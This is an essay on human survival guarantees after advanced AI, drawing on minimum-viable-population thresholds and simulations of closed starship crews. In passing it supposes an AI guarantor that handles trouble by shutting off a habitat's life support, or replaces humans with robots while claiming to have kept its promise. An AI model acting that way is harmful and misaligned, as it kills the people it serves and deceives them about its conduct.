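# How many people, how diverse and how independent: what a guarantee of human survival would have to keep in place

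## What a survival guarantee has to promise

A survival guarantee is a standing commitment, by people or by AI systems, that humanity will not die out. The idea comes mostly from writing about the world after advanced AI, but conservation biologists have long asked how many animals a species needs to survive, how varied they must be, and whether they should all live in one place. Human survival raises the same questions and some new ones, because people also depend on farms, power grids and hospitals, and on skills that a small group can forget.

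Long-term promises often fail because the people who make them die, their successors think differently, or other states invade. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on how advanced AI could make features of society long-lasting, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove several of these causes. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Such systems would not age. Their builders could store a detailed statement of a goal in many places and use digital error correction to keep it intact. Rival powers could jointly design an AI system around a compromise and give it the means to enforce that compromise, perhaps for millions of years. These claims are about what is feasible, not what is likely, and the least certain is that AI systems would stay faithful to a stored goal.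 Still, if anyone can make a promise that lasts that long, keeping humanity in existence is an obvious candidate.

### Setting a place aside

*Sanctuary for Humans*, a short online essay, starts from a worry about bias. Suppose people solve the safety problems of AI and then have to choose whether to fill the universe with biological humans much like those alive now or with something stranger, such as digital minds. The stranger future might be better, but people who expect it to replace them can hardly judge it fairly. The essay proposes that people first commit to reserving a sanctuary for humans forever, either Earth or the whole Solar System, and only then reason about everything else. This seems to give up very little, since the reachable universe could contain a septillion star systems and humans would keep only one.

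The essay's guarantee contains two promises. One is to "all currently alive humans", some eight billion people, and would lapse if they all died. The other reserves a place for humans as a species, and a guarantor could keep it with very few people alive. The essay doesn't specify a population size, probability or list of dangers for either promise.

Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, argue for a similar arrangement on ethical grounds. They propose that humans and other Earth-life keep Earth and some region around it, while advanced technology turns the rest of the accessible cosmos into whatever has the most moral value. They defend this mainly as a compromise. The Sun is one of at least 100 billion stars in the Milky Way, which is one of at least 100 billion galaxies, so people who want to remake the universe would give up almost nothing by leaving this region alone. The preserve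 is also a hedge. If the remaking goes wrong and produces nothing of value, Earth will still be there, unless the same failure breaks the boundary. Baum and Owe admit that they cannot definitively refute someone who wants to remake Earth too. They also leave open where the boundary runs and what happens inside it. Baum's online bibliography, *Publications*, lists a 2026 article of the same title in the journal *Futures*, with Baum as sole author.

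Anyone writing a survival guarantee would also have to decide who counts as human. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, point out that over long periods human descendants are likely to become a different species through genetic drift, random change in how common gene variants are. They therefore count genetic descendants, and even engineered successors, as part of human civilisation. That definition suits a study of the far future, but in a guarantee it would let the guarantor replace every biological human with robots and claim to have kept its word. A workable guarantee probably has to allow for humans gradually evolving into another species but rule out replacing them.

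A sceptical reply to generous proposals of this kind is that a few thousand three-toed sloths would be plenty to conserve their species, so an AI that wanted to keep humans as an example of theirs could likewise keep a few thousand, using far fewer resources. This does not answer the case for the promise to everyone now alive, since that promise is about individuals. It has some force against the promise to the species, because avoiding extinction does not obviously require billions of people. But it leaves out how long the population of a few thousand should last and what it should be able to withstand.

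### Alive, and likely to stay alive

In the same sceptical line of thought, the few thousand live in an orbital habitat, where the AI could deal with any trouble by shutting off the life support. This is nominal survival, in which some humans are alive but one ordinary failure could kill them all. A fault in the air supply could do so even if the AI never turned hostile. Secure survival means that humans are very likely to remain alive over a stated period and against stated threats. We cannot tell the two conditions apart by headcount, because they differ in what would happen if something broke.

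Even a secure guarantee of survival would not promise much else. A reader commenting on *Sanctuary for Humans* distinguishes humanity's survival from its control of the future, and a well-protected population could have the first without the second. It could also lack most of what people now call civilisation. Baum and colleagues treat extinction and the permanent loss of advanced civilisation as separate dangers, and a scattered population of foragers might be safe from extinction for a very long time. People may well want the guarantee to include freedom, comfort and universities, but each of these additions needs its own justification.

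### A probability, a period and a list of threats

A guarantee that humanity will survive can't be shown to have failed until everyone is dead, so it needs numbers if people are to check it in advance. *AGI and Lock-in* takes roughly the required approach to institutions. It describes a stable institution as one with a very high probability of lasting a very long time, and it allows that an institution may be stable against some things and not others.

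Let h be the annual hazard, the chance that a population dies out in a given year. If the hazard stays the same, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − h)^T. A 99% chance of surviving 1,000 years therefore requires a hazard of at most about 1 in 100,000 a year, and a 99% chance of surviving a million years requires at most about 1 in 100 million a year. For small hazards, the permitted hazard is roughly the permitted chance of failure divided by the number of years.

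| Chance of survival | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 950 | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 9.5 million |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 99.9% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |

*The highest constant annual hazard that meets each target (rounded).*

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how high the yearly risk of human extinction from natural causes could be, given only that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk had been 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been under one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been about 10%, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. The longer record of the genus *Homo*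 suggests a risk below 1 in 870,000 a year.

That last bound comfortably meets a 99% chance of survival over 1,000 years, but over a million years it allows a chance as low as about 32%. The real hazard may be much smaller than the bound, but we can't tell from the record. The record also covers only natural causes, and it comes from a species that lived in many groups in many places, so it is very weak evidence about the survival of a few hundred people in one building.

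Some targets are too strict for any survival record to confirm. In *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, Tonn (2009) derived acceptable risks at or below 10^-20 from three obligations to later generations (fairness, leaving them able to complete humanity's unfinished business, and keeping their options open). Read as an annual hazard, 10^-20 is about a hundred trillion times stricter than the *Homo* bound. By the same reasoning, even a clean record as long as the age of the universe, some 13 billion years, would only lower the bound to about 1 in 6 billion. A guarantor who promised 10^-20 would therefore be asking people to trust a design. A guarantee seems more useful if it covers a shorter period and admits a range of uncertainty. Tonn and Stiefel (2014), in *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, describe extinction risk over 1,000 years by lower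 and upper probabilities. A cautious guarantee would meet its target even if the upper probability were correct.

The list of threats a guarantee covers matters as much as the period. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, cites estimates that an eruption on the scale of Toba, the supervolcano that erupted 74,000 years ago, happens once every 60,000 to 6 million years. At the highest rate, a million-year guarantee would have to cover about 17 such eruptions. To keep the total risk of extinction at 1%, each could have at most a 0.06% chance of killing everyone, even if asteroids and war posed no risk. Volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could wipe out humanity, and some scholars think people would survive even an asteroid like the ten-kilometre one that struck 66 million years ago. These views presumably depend on how many people there are and how widely they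 are spread, so a population living in one valley would need a separate assessment.

Natural disasters are also the easy part of the list. A guarantee that covered only them would not be broken if a war or an engineered disease killed everyone. If an AI system is the guarantor, the list also has to include the system breaking down or changing its goals, because that failure matters most to the people who depend on the guarantee.

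A promise of survival forever makes sense only if the hazard keeps falling, because under any constant hazard above zero, however small, the chance of survival falls towards zero over time. Suppose the hazard starts at 1 in 20,000 a year and halves every century. The first century then carries a risk of about 0.5%, the next 0.25%, and so on. The infinite series adds up to about 1%, which leaves a 99% chance of surviving indefinitely. This is more plausible than it sounds, at least for the first few centuries, because a guarantor need not have everything in place at the start. *AGI and Lock-in* describes institutions that first make themselves secure for decades and use that time to prepare for hundreds of years. But the halving has to continue, including through the expansion of the Sun in a few billion years, and nobody can guarantee that it will.

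### Two ways of counting people

"A few thousand" is also ambiguous because it could refer to census size or effective population size. The census size is the number of people alive in the population. The effective population size is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variation as fast as the real one. In the idealised population, chance alone decides who leaves descendants. The effective size is usually well below the census size.

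An island with a census size of 120 might have 40 children, 40 adults of childbearing age and 40 people past it. Only the 40 adults of childbearing age can have more children, though the older people may help raise them. If those adults form 20 couples, and ten couples have four children each while the other ten have none, the next generation also numbers 40, but all its genes come from 20 people. The standard approximation for effective size in population genetics is (4N − 2) / (V + 2), where N is the number of potential parents and V is the variance in how many children they have. Here N is 40 and V is 4, so the effective size is about 26.

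So 120 people lose genetic variation about as fast as an ideal population of 26. If family size had varied only by chance, V would have been about 2 and the effective size about 40. A guarantee needs to specify both effective size, which determines how fast genetic variation is lost, and census size, which determines how many people can bring in a harvest and how many deaths the group can absorb. Both are used to estimate a third number, the minimum viable population, which is the smallest population with a stated chance of lasting a stated time.

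### Three populations to compare

Three imagined populations make these requirements easier to compare.

The shelter holds 500 people who depend on AI systems for air, food, water, power and medicine, and who could not take over if those systems failed. At the island's ratio of effective to census size (used only as an illustration, since real ratios vary), the shelter's effective size is about 110. Machine failure is the more urgent problem. If the machinery had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of failing beyond repair, the shelter would have about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years, whatever the health or genes of the residents. The shelter as described counts as nominal survival.

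The single city has one million people in one region, supplied by systems that AI operates and maintains. Its effective size would be around 220,000 at the same ratio, and it has room for every trade and profession. Judged by numbers alone, it is the best of the three. But it depends on its supply systems as the shelter does, only on a larger scale, and one regional disaster could reach everyone. A million people might manage to improvise a living after those systems stopped, where 500 could not, but the headcount alone is not enough to tell.

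The separate communities are ten groups of 10,000 people that can feed themselves. Together they have a tenth of the city's population. Each group would have an effective size of about 2,200 if it never exchanged members with the others. They would still have food if a failure starved the city, and a local disaster might destroy only one group. But they might not be able to make antibiotics or replace a worn-out turbine. Having ten groups also gives much less protection if a single pandemic can reach them all.

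## Minimum viable population and the general thresholds

Conservation biologists face a simpler version of the guarantor's problem, which is how many animals a species needs to be reasonably safe. The usual definition of a minimum viable population, given by the ecologist Mark Shaffer in 1981, is the smallest isolated population with a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years, allowing for luck in births and deaths, a changing environment, genetic change and natural catastrophes. This target allows an annual hazard of about 1 in 100,000. Flather, Hayward and colleagues point out in *Minimum viable populations* (2011) that Shaffer chose both numbers "tentatively and arbitrarily", because how much risk is acceptable isn't a purely scientific question. Later biologists mostly used a weaker standard, often a 95% chance over 50 to 100 years. Over 100 years, that allows an annual hazard of about 1 in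 2,000, roughly fifty times Shaffer's.

The definition of minimum viable population given in Rai (2003) applies to "any given species in any given habitat", so the minimum for people in a sealed shelter could differ a lot from the minimum for people on farmland. General thresholds arose because biologists had to set targets for species that nobody had studied closely.

### Luck, bad years, genes and catastrophes

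A very small group can die out through ordinary chance. Habitat loss had already shrunk the dusky seaside sparrow population when all its remaining young turned out to be one sex. The chance of ten young all being the same sex is 1 in 512, and with 100 young it is negligible. *Estimating Risk*, a National Academies Press chapter on extinction and the US Endangered Species Act, estimates that chance events in individual lives average out once a population reaches about 100.

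Bad years don't average out, because a drought or a hard winter hits everyone at once. The chapter's worked example is a population in a habitat that can support 100 adults. Its growth rate averages 0.1 when it has room to grow, but typically varies by about 0.3 either way. If individual luck were the only danger, the population would last 27 million generations on average. (The chapter's own formula seems to give ten times that, which makes no difference here.) The average is 1,900 generations if the changing environment is the only danger, and 145 with both, because a run of bad years shrinks the population until individual luck becomes dangerous. If the risk of extinction is the same in every generation, an average of 145 generations means about a 76% chance of lasting 40 generations, or roughly 1,000 years for people.

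The genetic threat is slower. Harmful gene variants that selection keeps rare in a large population can become common by chance in a small one, and relatives who have children together are more likely to pass on two copies of the same harmful variant. If this reduces health and fertility, the population shrinks further and the process speeds up. A small population also loses variation it might need to adapt to new conditions.

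Catastrophes are extremely bad years, caused by events such as epidemics and great fires. A larger population is more likely to have survivors. In models where each catastrophe kills a fixed share of the population, extinction happens only when several strike close together, so the speed of recovery matters as well as the number of survivors. Living in several places also helps, as long as the catastrophes are local.

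### How a population viability analysis works

A population viability analysis is a computer simulation of these threats acting together. A biologist uses field data to estimate birth and death rates and how much they vary from year to year. The program then moves an imaginary population forward one year at a time, drawing births, deaths, weather and catastrophes at random. Because each run turns out differently, the biologist repeats the simulation many times. If 80 of 1,000 runs starting with 200 animals end in extinction within a century, the estimated risk is 8%. The biologist then tries larger starting populations until the risk falls to the chosen limit. The smallest population that meets the limit is the minimum viable population.

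Shaffer, in *Determining Minimum Viable Population Sizes for the Grizzly Bear*, estimated that the bears of Yellowstone National Park needed a population of 35 to 70 for a 95% chance of surviving 100 years. Later estimates for grizzlies, which other researchers adjusted to a common standard of a 99% chance of surviving 40 generations, range from 395 to 44,259. The stricter target accounts for some of the increase over Shaffer's figure, but not for the hundredfold spread among the later estimates, which all share that target. Results depend heavily on which threats the model includes and how many years of data it uses. Flather and colleagues report that many biologists came to trust these models more for comparing risks than for predicting when an extinction will happen.

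### From 50/500 to 100/1,000

The best-known rule of thumb comes from genetics rather than simulation. In 1980 Ian Franklin proposed a minimum effective population size of 50 for the short term and 500 for the long term. He based the 50 on animal breeders' opinions, and limited data from farm and laboratory animals, about how much inbreeding a population can tolerate. He based the 500 on the balance between mutation, which adds genetic variation each generation, and drift, which removes it faster in smaller populations. He estimated that at about 500 the gains would match the losses for a typical measurable trait, so the population could keep evolving indefinitely.

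Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014), in *Genetics in conservation management*, proposed doubling both numbers. Inbreeding does more damage in harsh wild conditions than on farms, and they calculated that five generations at an effective size of 50 would cut a wild population's fitness (its survival and reproduction) by about 26%. They set 10% as the largest loss a manager should tolerate. Staying within that limit would require an effective size of 142 by their calculation, but they settled on "at least 100" because data were limited and selection might remove some of the harmful variants. The same calculation gives a loss of about 14% at an effective size of 100, which exceeds their 10% limit.

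Frankham and colleagues objected that Franklin had used the wrong kind of trait to set his long-term threshold. Evolution works through survival and reproduction, and much of the genetic variation in these traits consists of rare, mildly harmful variants that drift easily removes. Some of those variants become useful when conditions change. In experiments, fruit flies were kept for 51 to 67 generations at effective sizes of up to 500. Visible mutations of this kind were 37% more frequent in flies newly caught from the wild than in the populations of 500. From this and from theory, Frankham and colleagues concluded that a population needs an effective size of at least 1,000.

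Franklin, Jamieson and Allendorf replied that 50/500 was still valid, and Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014) answered that even their doubling was conservative. Jamieson and Allendorf (2012) had already complained of "considerable misunderstanding" about the role of genetics in setting minimum populations. Both 50/500 and 100/1,000 are targets for keeping genetic variation, and neither comes with a probability of survival. Frankham and colleagues themselves say that populations below 1,000 are not doomed in the short or medium term. Russell Lande had argued in *Genetics and Demography in Biological Conservation* that births and deaths usually matter sooner than genes in wild populations. A guarantor who met the 1,000 rule would still have to show that the population could survive a famine.

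### Where 5,000 adults comes from

The other famous threshold is a census size. Traill, Brook and colleagues concluded in *Pragmatic population viability targets in a rapidly changing world* (2010) that a population needs at least 5,000 adults. To reach this figure, they first collected results from population viability analyses. Reed and colleagues, in *Estimates of minimum viable population sizes for vertebrates* (2003), had simulated 102 species to estimate the population size that gives each a 99% chance of lasting 40 generations. Traill and colleagues give the median of those results as 5,816, and the median in their own earlier survey of 212 species as 4,169. They also converted Franklin's 500, which is an effective size, into a number of adults. The effective size of wild populations averages about a tenth of the number of adults, so 500 becomes about 5,000.

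The agreement is weaker than it looks. Frankham and colleagues put the average ratio of effective population size to adults at 0.1 to 0.2. Franklin's effective size of 500 would require 2,500 adults at a ratio of 0.2, and Frankham's 1,000 would require as many as 10,000 at the lower ratio. Traill and colleagues also acknowledge that the two methods measure partly different things.

| Rule | Purpose | Effective size | Adults needed |
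|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin, short term | Limit inbreeding for about five generations | 50 | 250 to 500 |
| Frankham and colleagues, short term | The same, in the wild | 100 | 500 to 1,000 |
| Franklin, long term | Keep the ability to evolve | 500 | 2,500 to 5,000 |
| Frankham and colleagues, long term | The same, for survival and reproduction | 1,000 | 5,000 to 10,000 |
| Traill and colleagues | Long-term survival | 500 to 1,000 | 5,000 |

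*The first four rules set an effective size and the last sets a number of adults. The conversions use ratios of 0.1 to 0.2.*

These ratios are lower than the one from the island of 120 people, where the effective size of 26 was about 0.22 of the whole population, children included, and about a third of the adults. This is partly because the averages for wild animals account for rises and falls in population over the generations, which lower the effective size. A human population that stayed the same size, and whose families had fairly equal numbers of children, could have a higher ratio than wild animals, but one that had recently crashed might not.

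### The case against a universal number

Flather and colleagues reexamined the data behind the 5,000 and found that they couldn't support it. Reed and colleagues had wanted estimates based on 40 generations of observation, but biologists had followed half of the 102 populations for less than two generations. Reed and colleagues therefore fitted one line relating length of study to estimated minimum and used it to adjust every species' estimate to 40 generations. There is no theoretical reason to expect longer studies to shift every species' estimate in the same way. When Flather and colleagues allowed only for uncertainty in the line's slope, the ranges for individual species extended as low as 425 animals and as high as 54,712. For 61 of the 102 species, the range did not include 5,000.

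The survey of 212 species had a similar weakness. It adjusted for the target probability, the period, and whether each analysis included inbreeding and catastrophes, but these factors explained only 6.3% of the variation. Among 52 species with more than one estimate, the highest was typically about 15 times the lowest, even after adjustment. For the mountain gorilla, estimates ran from 630 to 11,919. Flather and colleagues argue that estimates this scattered would hide most real differences between the major groups of animals, so one number may not suit them all, even though Reed and colleagues found no significant difference.

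The estimate also depends on which populations are included. A third analysis, of 1,198 populations, gave a median minimum of 1,181, but many of those populations were already declining. Among the roughly stable ones, the median was 355. A species that is losing its habitat can die out from almost any starting number. The passenger pigeon once numbered 3 to 5 billion and still went extinct.

Brook, Bradshaw, Traill and Frankham replied in *Minimum viable population* (2011) that they had never claimed a magic number, although a popular summary of the 2010 review had used that phrase. They agreed that a good model of a particular species is better than a general rule, but argued that managers need some number because most threatened species have no such model and expert intuition is unreliable. They also accused their critics of ignoring the genetic evidence, and noted that the critics themselves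 suspected that long-term survival takes "thousands (not hundreds)" of individuals in several populations. Flather, Hayward and colleagues observed in their rejoinder, *A general target for MVPs*, that the reply offered no evidence against the technical problems they had found.

That seems right, and the statistical case against 5,000 holds. The practical defence is also weaker for humans than for a rare frog, because demographers know human birth and death rates very well. A guarantor can simulate a human population directly, as researchers have done for hypothetical starship crews. Only the rough size of the general figure holds up, and both sides accept it.

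Governments have since adopted one of the older thresholds, an effective size of 500, as a common measure of genetic health. The Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, a 2022 international agreement, includes a headline indicator for the share of populations within species that exceed this size. Countries without genetic data can estimate effective size from the number of adults, and at the usual ratio of 0.1 the cut-off is again 5,000 adults. The indicator doesn't settle how large a population must be to avoid extinction.

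### What changes when the animals are people

People can act against each of the four threats. They can plan births, and medicine prevents many early deaths. Stored food evens out bad years, which may help more than adding people. In the example habitat for 100 adults, halving the variance in growth raises the average time to extinction from 1,900 generations to more than 4 million, if the environment is the only danger. Medical care may also reduce the harm from inbreeding. Many simulations use a lower estimate of this harm, based on deaths of young animals in captivity. With that estimate, five generations at an effective size of 50 would reduce survival of the young by about 7%, which nearly supports Franklin's threshold of 50 for people in good care.

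All of this lasts only as long as the granaries and clinics do. People also reproduce slowly, so they recover slowly from a crash, and they can cause catastrophes of their own, whose frequency we can't reliably estimate from the past. Wild animals find their own food, while people in the shelter depend on machines to keep their habitat livable. The standard simulations take the habitat as given and estimate whether the population can persist in it.

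At the island's ratio, the shelter's effective size is about 110, just above the short-term threshold of 100 and far below the threshold of 500. If two-thirds of its 500 people are adults, the ratios from wild populations give an effective size of only 33 to 67. Adding people would raise the effective size but would not make the machinery less likely to break down. At the 1 in 1,000 annual risk of breakdown used earlier, a population of 5,000 adults would still face 100 times the annual risk that Shaffer's standard allows.

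The single city's population is many times larger than every threshold, but so was the passenger pigeon's before it went extinct. A threshold for one isolated population does not measure the risk from a disaster that covers the whole region.

Each of the ten separate communities has about 6,700 adults, so each exceeds the 5,000 threshold on its own. Each community's effective size is about 2,200 at the island's ratio, or 670 to 1,330 at the ratios for wild populations. In the worst case, it would therefore meet Franklin's threshold of 500 but not the revised threshold of 1,000. Regular marriages between communities would largely remove that shortfall, but exchanging members with the other nine would also make it easier for a pandemic to reach each community.

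## Models of closed human populations and the births they need

Most simulations of small, closed human populations come from researchers who study voyages to other stars. A ship that took centuries to arrive would carry many generations, and nobody could join or leave on the way. People in a sealed shelter would be in much the same position. *Water and air consumption aboard interstellar arks* (2020) notes that HERITAGE, one of the most detailed of these simulations, could also model an island community or an isolated tribe.

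Published minimums for such a crew range from about 80 people to 44,000. The range comes partly from small disagreements about biology, but mostly from different assumptions about how long the crew must last, which disasters it must survive and what rules it follows about having children.

### Moore's families and Smith's reserve

The anthropologist John Moore started from the small bands in which hunter-gatherers lived and migrated. His program, ETHNOPOP, simulated individuals' marriages, childbirths and deaths, and could vary marriage customs such as polygyny (one man having several wives). Later papers disagree about the minimum population he found for a voyage of about 200 years. *HERITAGE* (Marin, 2017) gives 150 to 180 people, while *World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives 80 to 150.

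Moore thought families would cope with the strain better than a conventional crew, according to SpaceDaily's *The Kin Of Deep Space* (2002). His founders would be young, childless married couples, and each couple would have about two children late in the woman's fertile years. Late births mean fewer generations in 200 years, so the crew loses less genetic variation. They also keep the population in distinct age groups, which limits the number of children and old people who need support at any one time. SpaceWar reported that Moore also said the delay would give the founders a few years to settle in before they had children.

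Moore's own program, ETHNOPOP, gives some reason to worry about small crews. In its simulations of closed bands, larger bands lasted longer, but every band eventually died out because it ran short of people of the right age and sex to have children together. Moore's voyagers only had to last a couple of centuries, and he expected them to return to Earth, where they could marry into a large population again. ETHNOPOP could also simulate epidemics and disasters, but Moore never used that feature for a space voyage.

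Cameron Smith, another anthropologist, wanted the crew to found a new population when it arrived. He looked at minimum viable populations for other vertebrates and at the size of natural human breeding populations, which he put at around 10,000. He calculated that between 14,000 and 44,000 people would have to set out if at least 10,000 were to arrive after genetic drift and a catastrophe on the way. Smith (2014) recommended 40,000 for a voyage of five generations, or about 150 years.

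He gives this crew an effective size of 23,400, apparently by counting everyone of reproductive age and ignoring differences in family size. At the ratio of effective size to total population from the island of 120 people, 40,000 people would have an effective size of about 8,800, still far above every genetic threshold that conservation biologists have proposed.

Smith's paper also reports simulations by his colleague William Gardner-O'Kearny, in which about 2,000 people could last for some centuries if births, deaths and finding a partner were the only concerns. In one set, several separate populations of 1,000 had room to grow to just under 6,000. One of them collapsed within 210 years, after a random catastrophe left too few people of suitable ages to pair up. Smith still set 10,000 as the absolute minimum, and Centauri Dreams' *Optimal Worldship Populations* (2014) quotes him as saying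 that this many could survive "even a bad disease sweep".

So Smith and Moore disagree less about biology than the gap between their numbers would imply. Smith told Live Science, for *What's the minimum number of people needed to survive an apocalypse?*, that populations in the low hundreds can probably survive for many centuries, but he compared setting off with the bare minimum to flying to New York with just enough fuel to reach the runway. According to Hein and colleagues, the main difference concerns catastrophes. Moore's hunter-gatherers could walk away from a local disaster, and if one band died, others carried on, whereas people on a ship have nowhere to go and no other bands. The shelter is like Smith's ship, while the ten separate communities are closer to Moore's bands.

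### A year in HERITAGE

Frédéric Marin, an astrophysicist, wrote HERITAGE to test figures like these. Like a population viability analysis, it draws uncertain events at random and repeats the whole voyage, usually 100 times. It begins by creating every member of the crew individually, with a sex, an age, a date of death and a fertility status. For each woman it also draws the number of children she can have. It then repeats the same steps every year:

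1. If a catastrophe is due that year, the program removes a fixed share of the crew.
2. It removes everyone who has reached their date of death, and a few others at random to represent accidents and sudden illness.
3. For each woman of permitted age, it picks a man at random. It checks that both are fertile, that she is not already pregnant, and that they are not too closely related.
4. A pair that passes has a 75% chance of a pregnancy that year. The program then creates a child, or occasionally twins, with an even chance of each sex.
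5. Everyone gets a year older.

HERITAGE measures how closely a couple is related by calculating their child's inbreeding coefficient, the chance that the child's two copies of a gene are identical because both came from the same ancestor. Each ancestor that the parents share adds (1/2)^(P + M + 1), where P is the number of generations from the father back to that ancestor and M the number from the mother. First cousins share two grandparents, each two generations back on both sides. Each grandparent adds 1/32, so the child's coefficient is 1/16, or 6.25%. For the child of a brother and sister it is 25%. The user can forbid births above any chosen coefficient. If the user allows births above 10%, HERITAGE halves those children's life expectancy, although Marin admits that the real effect in humans is unclear.

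Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the Minimal Crew*, used the program to simulate a 6,300-year voyage to Proxima Centauri b, a planet of the star nearest the Sun. The trip would take that long at the top speed of a NASA solar probe. The ship has room for 500 people, and a plague-like catastrophe kills 30% of them in year 2500. While the crew is smaller than 450, women have three children on average. Once it reaches 450, no woman may conceive until deaths bring the number back below 450.

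For their main result, Marin and Beluffi forbade all inbreeding and allowed births only to people aged 32 to 40. With 50 founders (25 couples), 50% of voyages failed, give or take 15 points. With 60 founders, about 30% failed. Crews that grew early filled the ship and lasted to the end, while those that started badly ran out of unrelated partners, and most were gone after about 500 years. With 68 founders, between 2% and 6% of voyages failed, and with 98 founders, none of the 100 voyages did.

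### What the 98 leaves out

If the true failure rate were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 100 simulated voyages would succeed. The failures at smaller crew sizes all came in the first 1,000 years, so a perfect record in 100 runs isn't enough to establish whether 98 people would meet Shaffer's standard of a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 years.

The catastrophe is also an easy test, because by year 2500 every surviving crew had filled the ship. If the same disaster struck on the first day, it would leave 69 of the 98 founders. Crews of about that size usually succeeded, so the crew would probably survive one early disaster. Marin and Beluffi accept that repeated, early or deadlier disasters could be fatal, but did not explore them.

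HERITAGE's ban on inbreeding presumably ignores distant shared ancestors. In a closed population of about 450, any two people will almost certainly share an ancestor within 20 generations or so, and the voyage lasts far longer than that, so a strict ban would eventually rule out nearly every couple. Ignoring distant ancestors would also explain why only about 10% of the crew counted as inbred when Marin and Beluffi lifted the ban.

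More importantly, Marin and Beluffi call 98 a lower limit because the simulation leaves out mutation, natural selection and genetic drift. At the island's ratio, a crew of 450 would have an effective size of about 100, a fifth of Franklin's long-term threshold, and would remain that small for more than 150 generations. Later versions of HERITAGE give each simulated person a genome, and Live Science reports that a follow-up study by Marin and colleagues found 500 founders a safer choice.

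Marin's first paper also assumes that the ship runs itself or needs only very simple work from the crew. The simulation therefore leaves out the most urgent danger for a shelter, which is that the people inside can't keep it running.

Smith and Marin later joined Andreas Hein and Kai Staats in comparing the published estimates. They suggested designing ships around villages of 500 to 1,000 people, which could exchange visitors and marriage partners but isolate themselves during an epidemic. Eight villages of 500 would make a crew of 4,000. This figure is a judgement rather than the output of a simulation, but the researchers behind the estimates of 98 and 44,000 agreed on it.

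| Estimate | Founders | Period | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore | 80 to 180 | About 200 years | The crew survives without serious inbreeding |
| Smith | 14,000 to 44,000 | Five generations | At least 10,000 people arrive, even after a catastrophe |
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | 6,300 years | All 100 simulated voyages arrive, with no inbreeding |
| Hein and colleagues | About 4,000 | Several centuries | A healthy population arrives, with a margin for disasters |

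*The main estimates for closed crews.*

Almost any starting number can be enough if the period is short and success is loosely defined. *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023) reports a minimum of 22 people, but a colony counted as stable if it stayed above ten people for 28 years, and the model was run five times for each starting size. Jean-Marc Salotti's estimate of 110 settlers for Mars concerns a different question, whether a colony has enough working hours to supply itself.

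### Why 14,000 people died out and 150 did not

The most useful result in the HERITAGE papers is about birth rules. Marin first simulated Moore's and Smith's crews for 200 years under Moore's rules, with an average of two children per woman and births only between the ages of 35 and 40. Moore's crew of 150 shrank to about 56, and Smith's crew of 14,000 to 6,171. A catastrophe in year 75 caused part of the loss, but too few births caused more of it.

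The women on board must average about two children each to replace everyone who dies, but not all of them have two. In Marin's settings a tenth of women are infertile, so if the rest average two children, the overall average is only about 1.8. It falls further because some women die before 35 and others do not conceive in the five years allowed.

When Marin and Beluffi extended the same rules to the 6,300-year voyage, the starting population of 150 died out after about a tenth of the trip, or roughly 630 years, and the one of 14,000 died out by about year 1300. Starting with 93 times as many people only about doubled the time to extinction. This is expected if a population shrinks by the same fraction each generation, because its survival time then grows with the logarithm of its starting size, and the logarithm of 14,000 is only 1.9 times that of 150.

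Under the adaptive rules, where women had three children on average whenever there was room, a crew that began with 150 founders lasted all 6,300 years and recovered from the catastrophe. But when Marin and Beluffi kept Moore's rule that people could have children only between ages 35 and 40, the crew died out even with the adaptive rules, not much later than the group of 14,000 had. The founders' distinct age groups blurred over the centuries, and at any given time too few people were of permitted age. The crew lasted only when people could start having children at 33 or younger.

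A population can also have too many births. In another of Marin's runs, 150 people could have children from age 18, with an average of three per woman, and within two generations they had outgrown a ship built for 500. A closed population with limited room fails, whatever its size, unless births stay close to replacement over the long run.

This would be harder in practice than it is in HERITAGE. The program draws a number of children for each woman, and she has them if age, fertility and a suitable partner allow. A rule that permits three children on average therefore produces nearly that many, although real people allowed three may choose to have one.

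### How many births are enough

Demographers usually put replacement fertility at 2.1 children per woman, the level at which each generation is as large as the last. The figure is above two because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children. Where only 60% of children live to have children of their own, replacement rises to about 3.3. So if the shelter's medical system failed, its residents would need many more births, and childbirth would also be more dangerous.

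The average also includes women who have no children. If one woman in ten has none, the others need about 2.33 each to bring the average up to 2.1. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026) gives a similar figure for a space settlement, 2.34 births per woman who has children, under its own assumptions about survival and fertility.

A higher figure, 2.7 children per woman, comes from *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions* (Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues, 2025), which modelled the descendants of a single woman rather than a whole population. Its summary says that fertility should exceed 2.7 to avoid extinction, and Fortune (2025) reported that human populations need at least 2.7 children per woman to reliably avoid extinction in the long term.

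Cuaresma and colleagues model a single family's lineage in which each woman has a random number of children around a fixed average. When the average is two, about 14% of women have none. Each child is equally likely to be a boy or a girl, and in the basic version every child survives to adulthood. The lineage ends if a generation lacks either males or females. They calculate that at an average of 2.7 or below, every lineage eventually dies out. Above 2.7 a lineage has some chance of lasting, but the chance is small just above it.

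The claim that extinction is certain below 2.7 children per woman is doubtful too. Cuaresma and colleagues also simulated 100 lineages at an average of 2.1. Within 20 generations, 94 had died out without ever reaching ten people, but the other six kept growing. Cuaresma and colleagues describe the six as exceptions to certain extinction, but extinction is not certain if a lineage has a 6% chance of lasting growth. At 2.1 children, a woman has 1.05 daughters on average, so a lineage that gets through its early bad luck tends to keep growing, and luck matters less as it gets larger.

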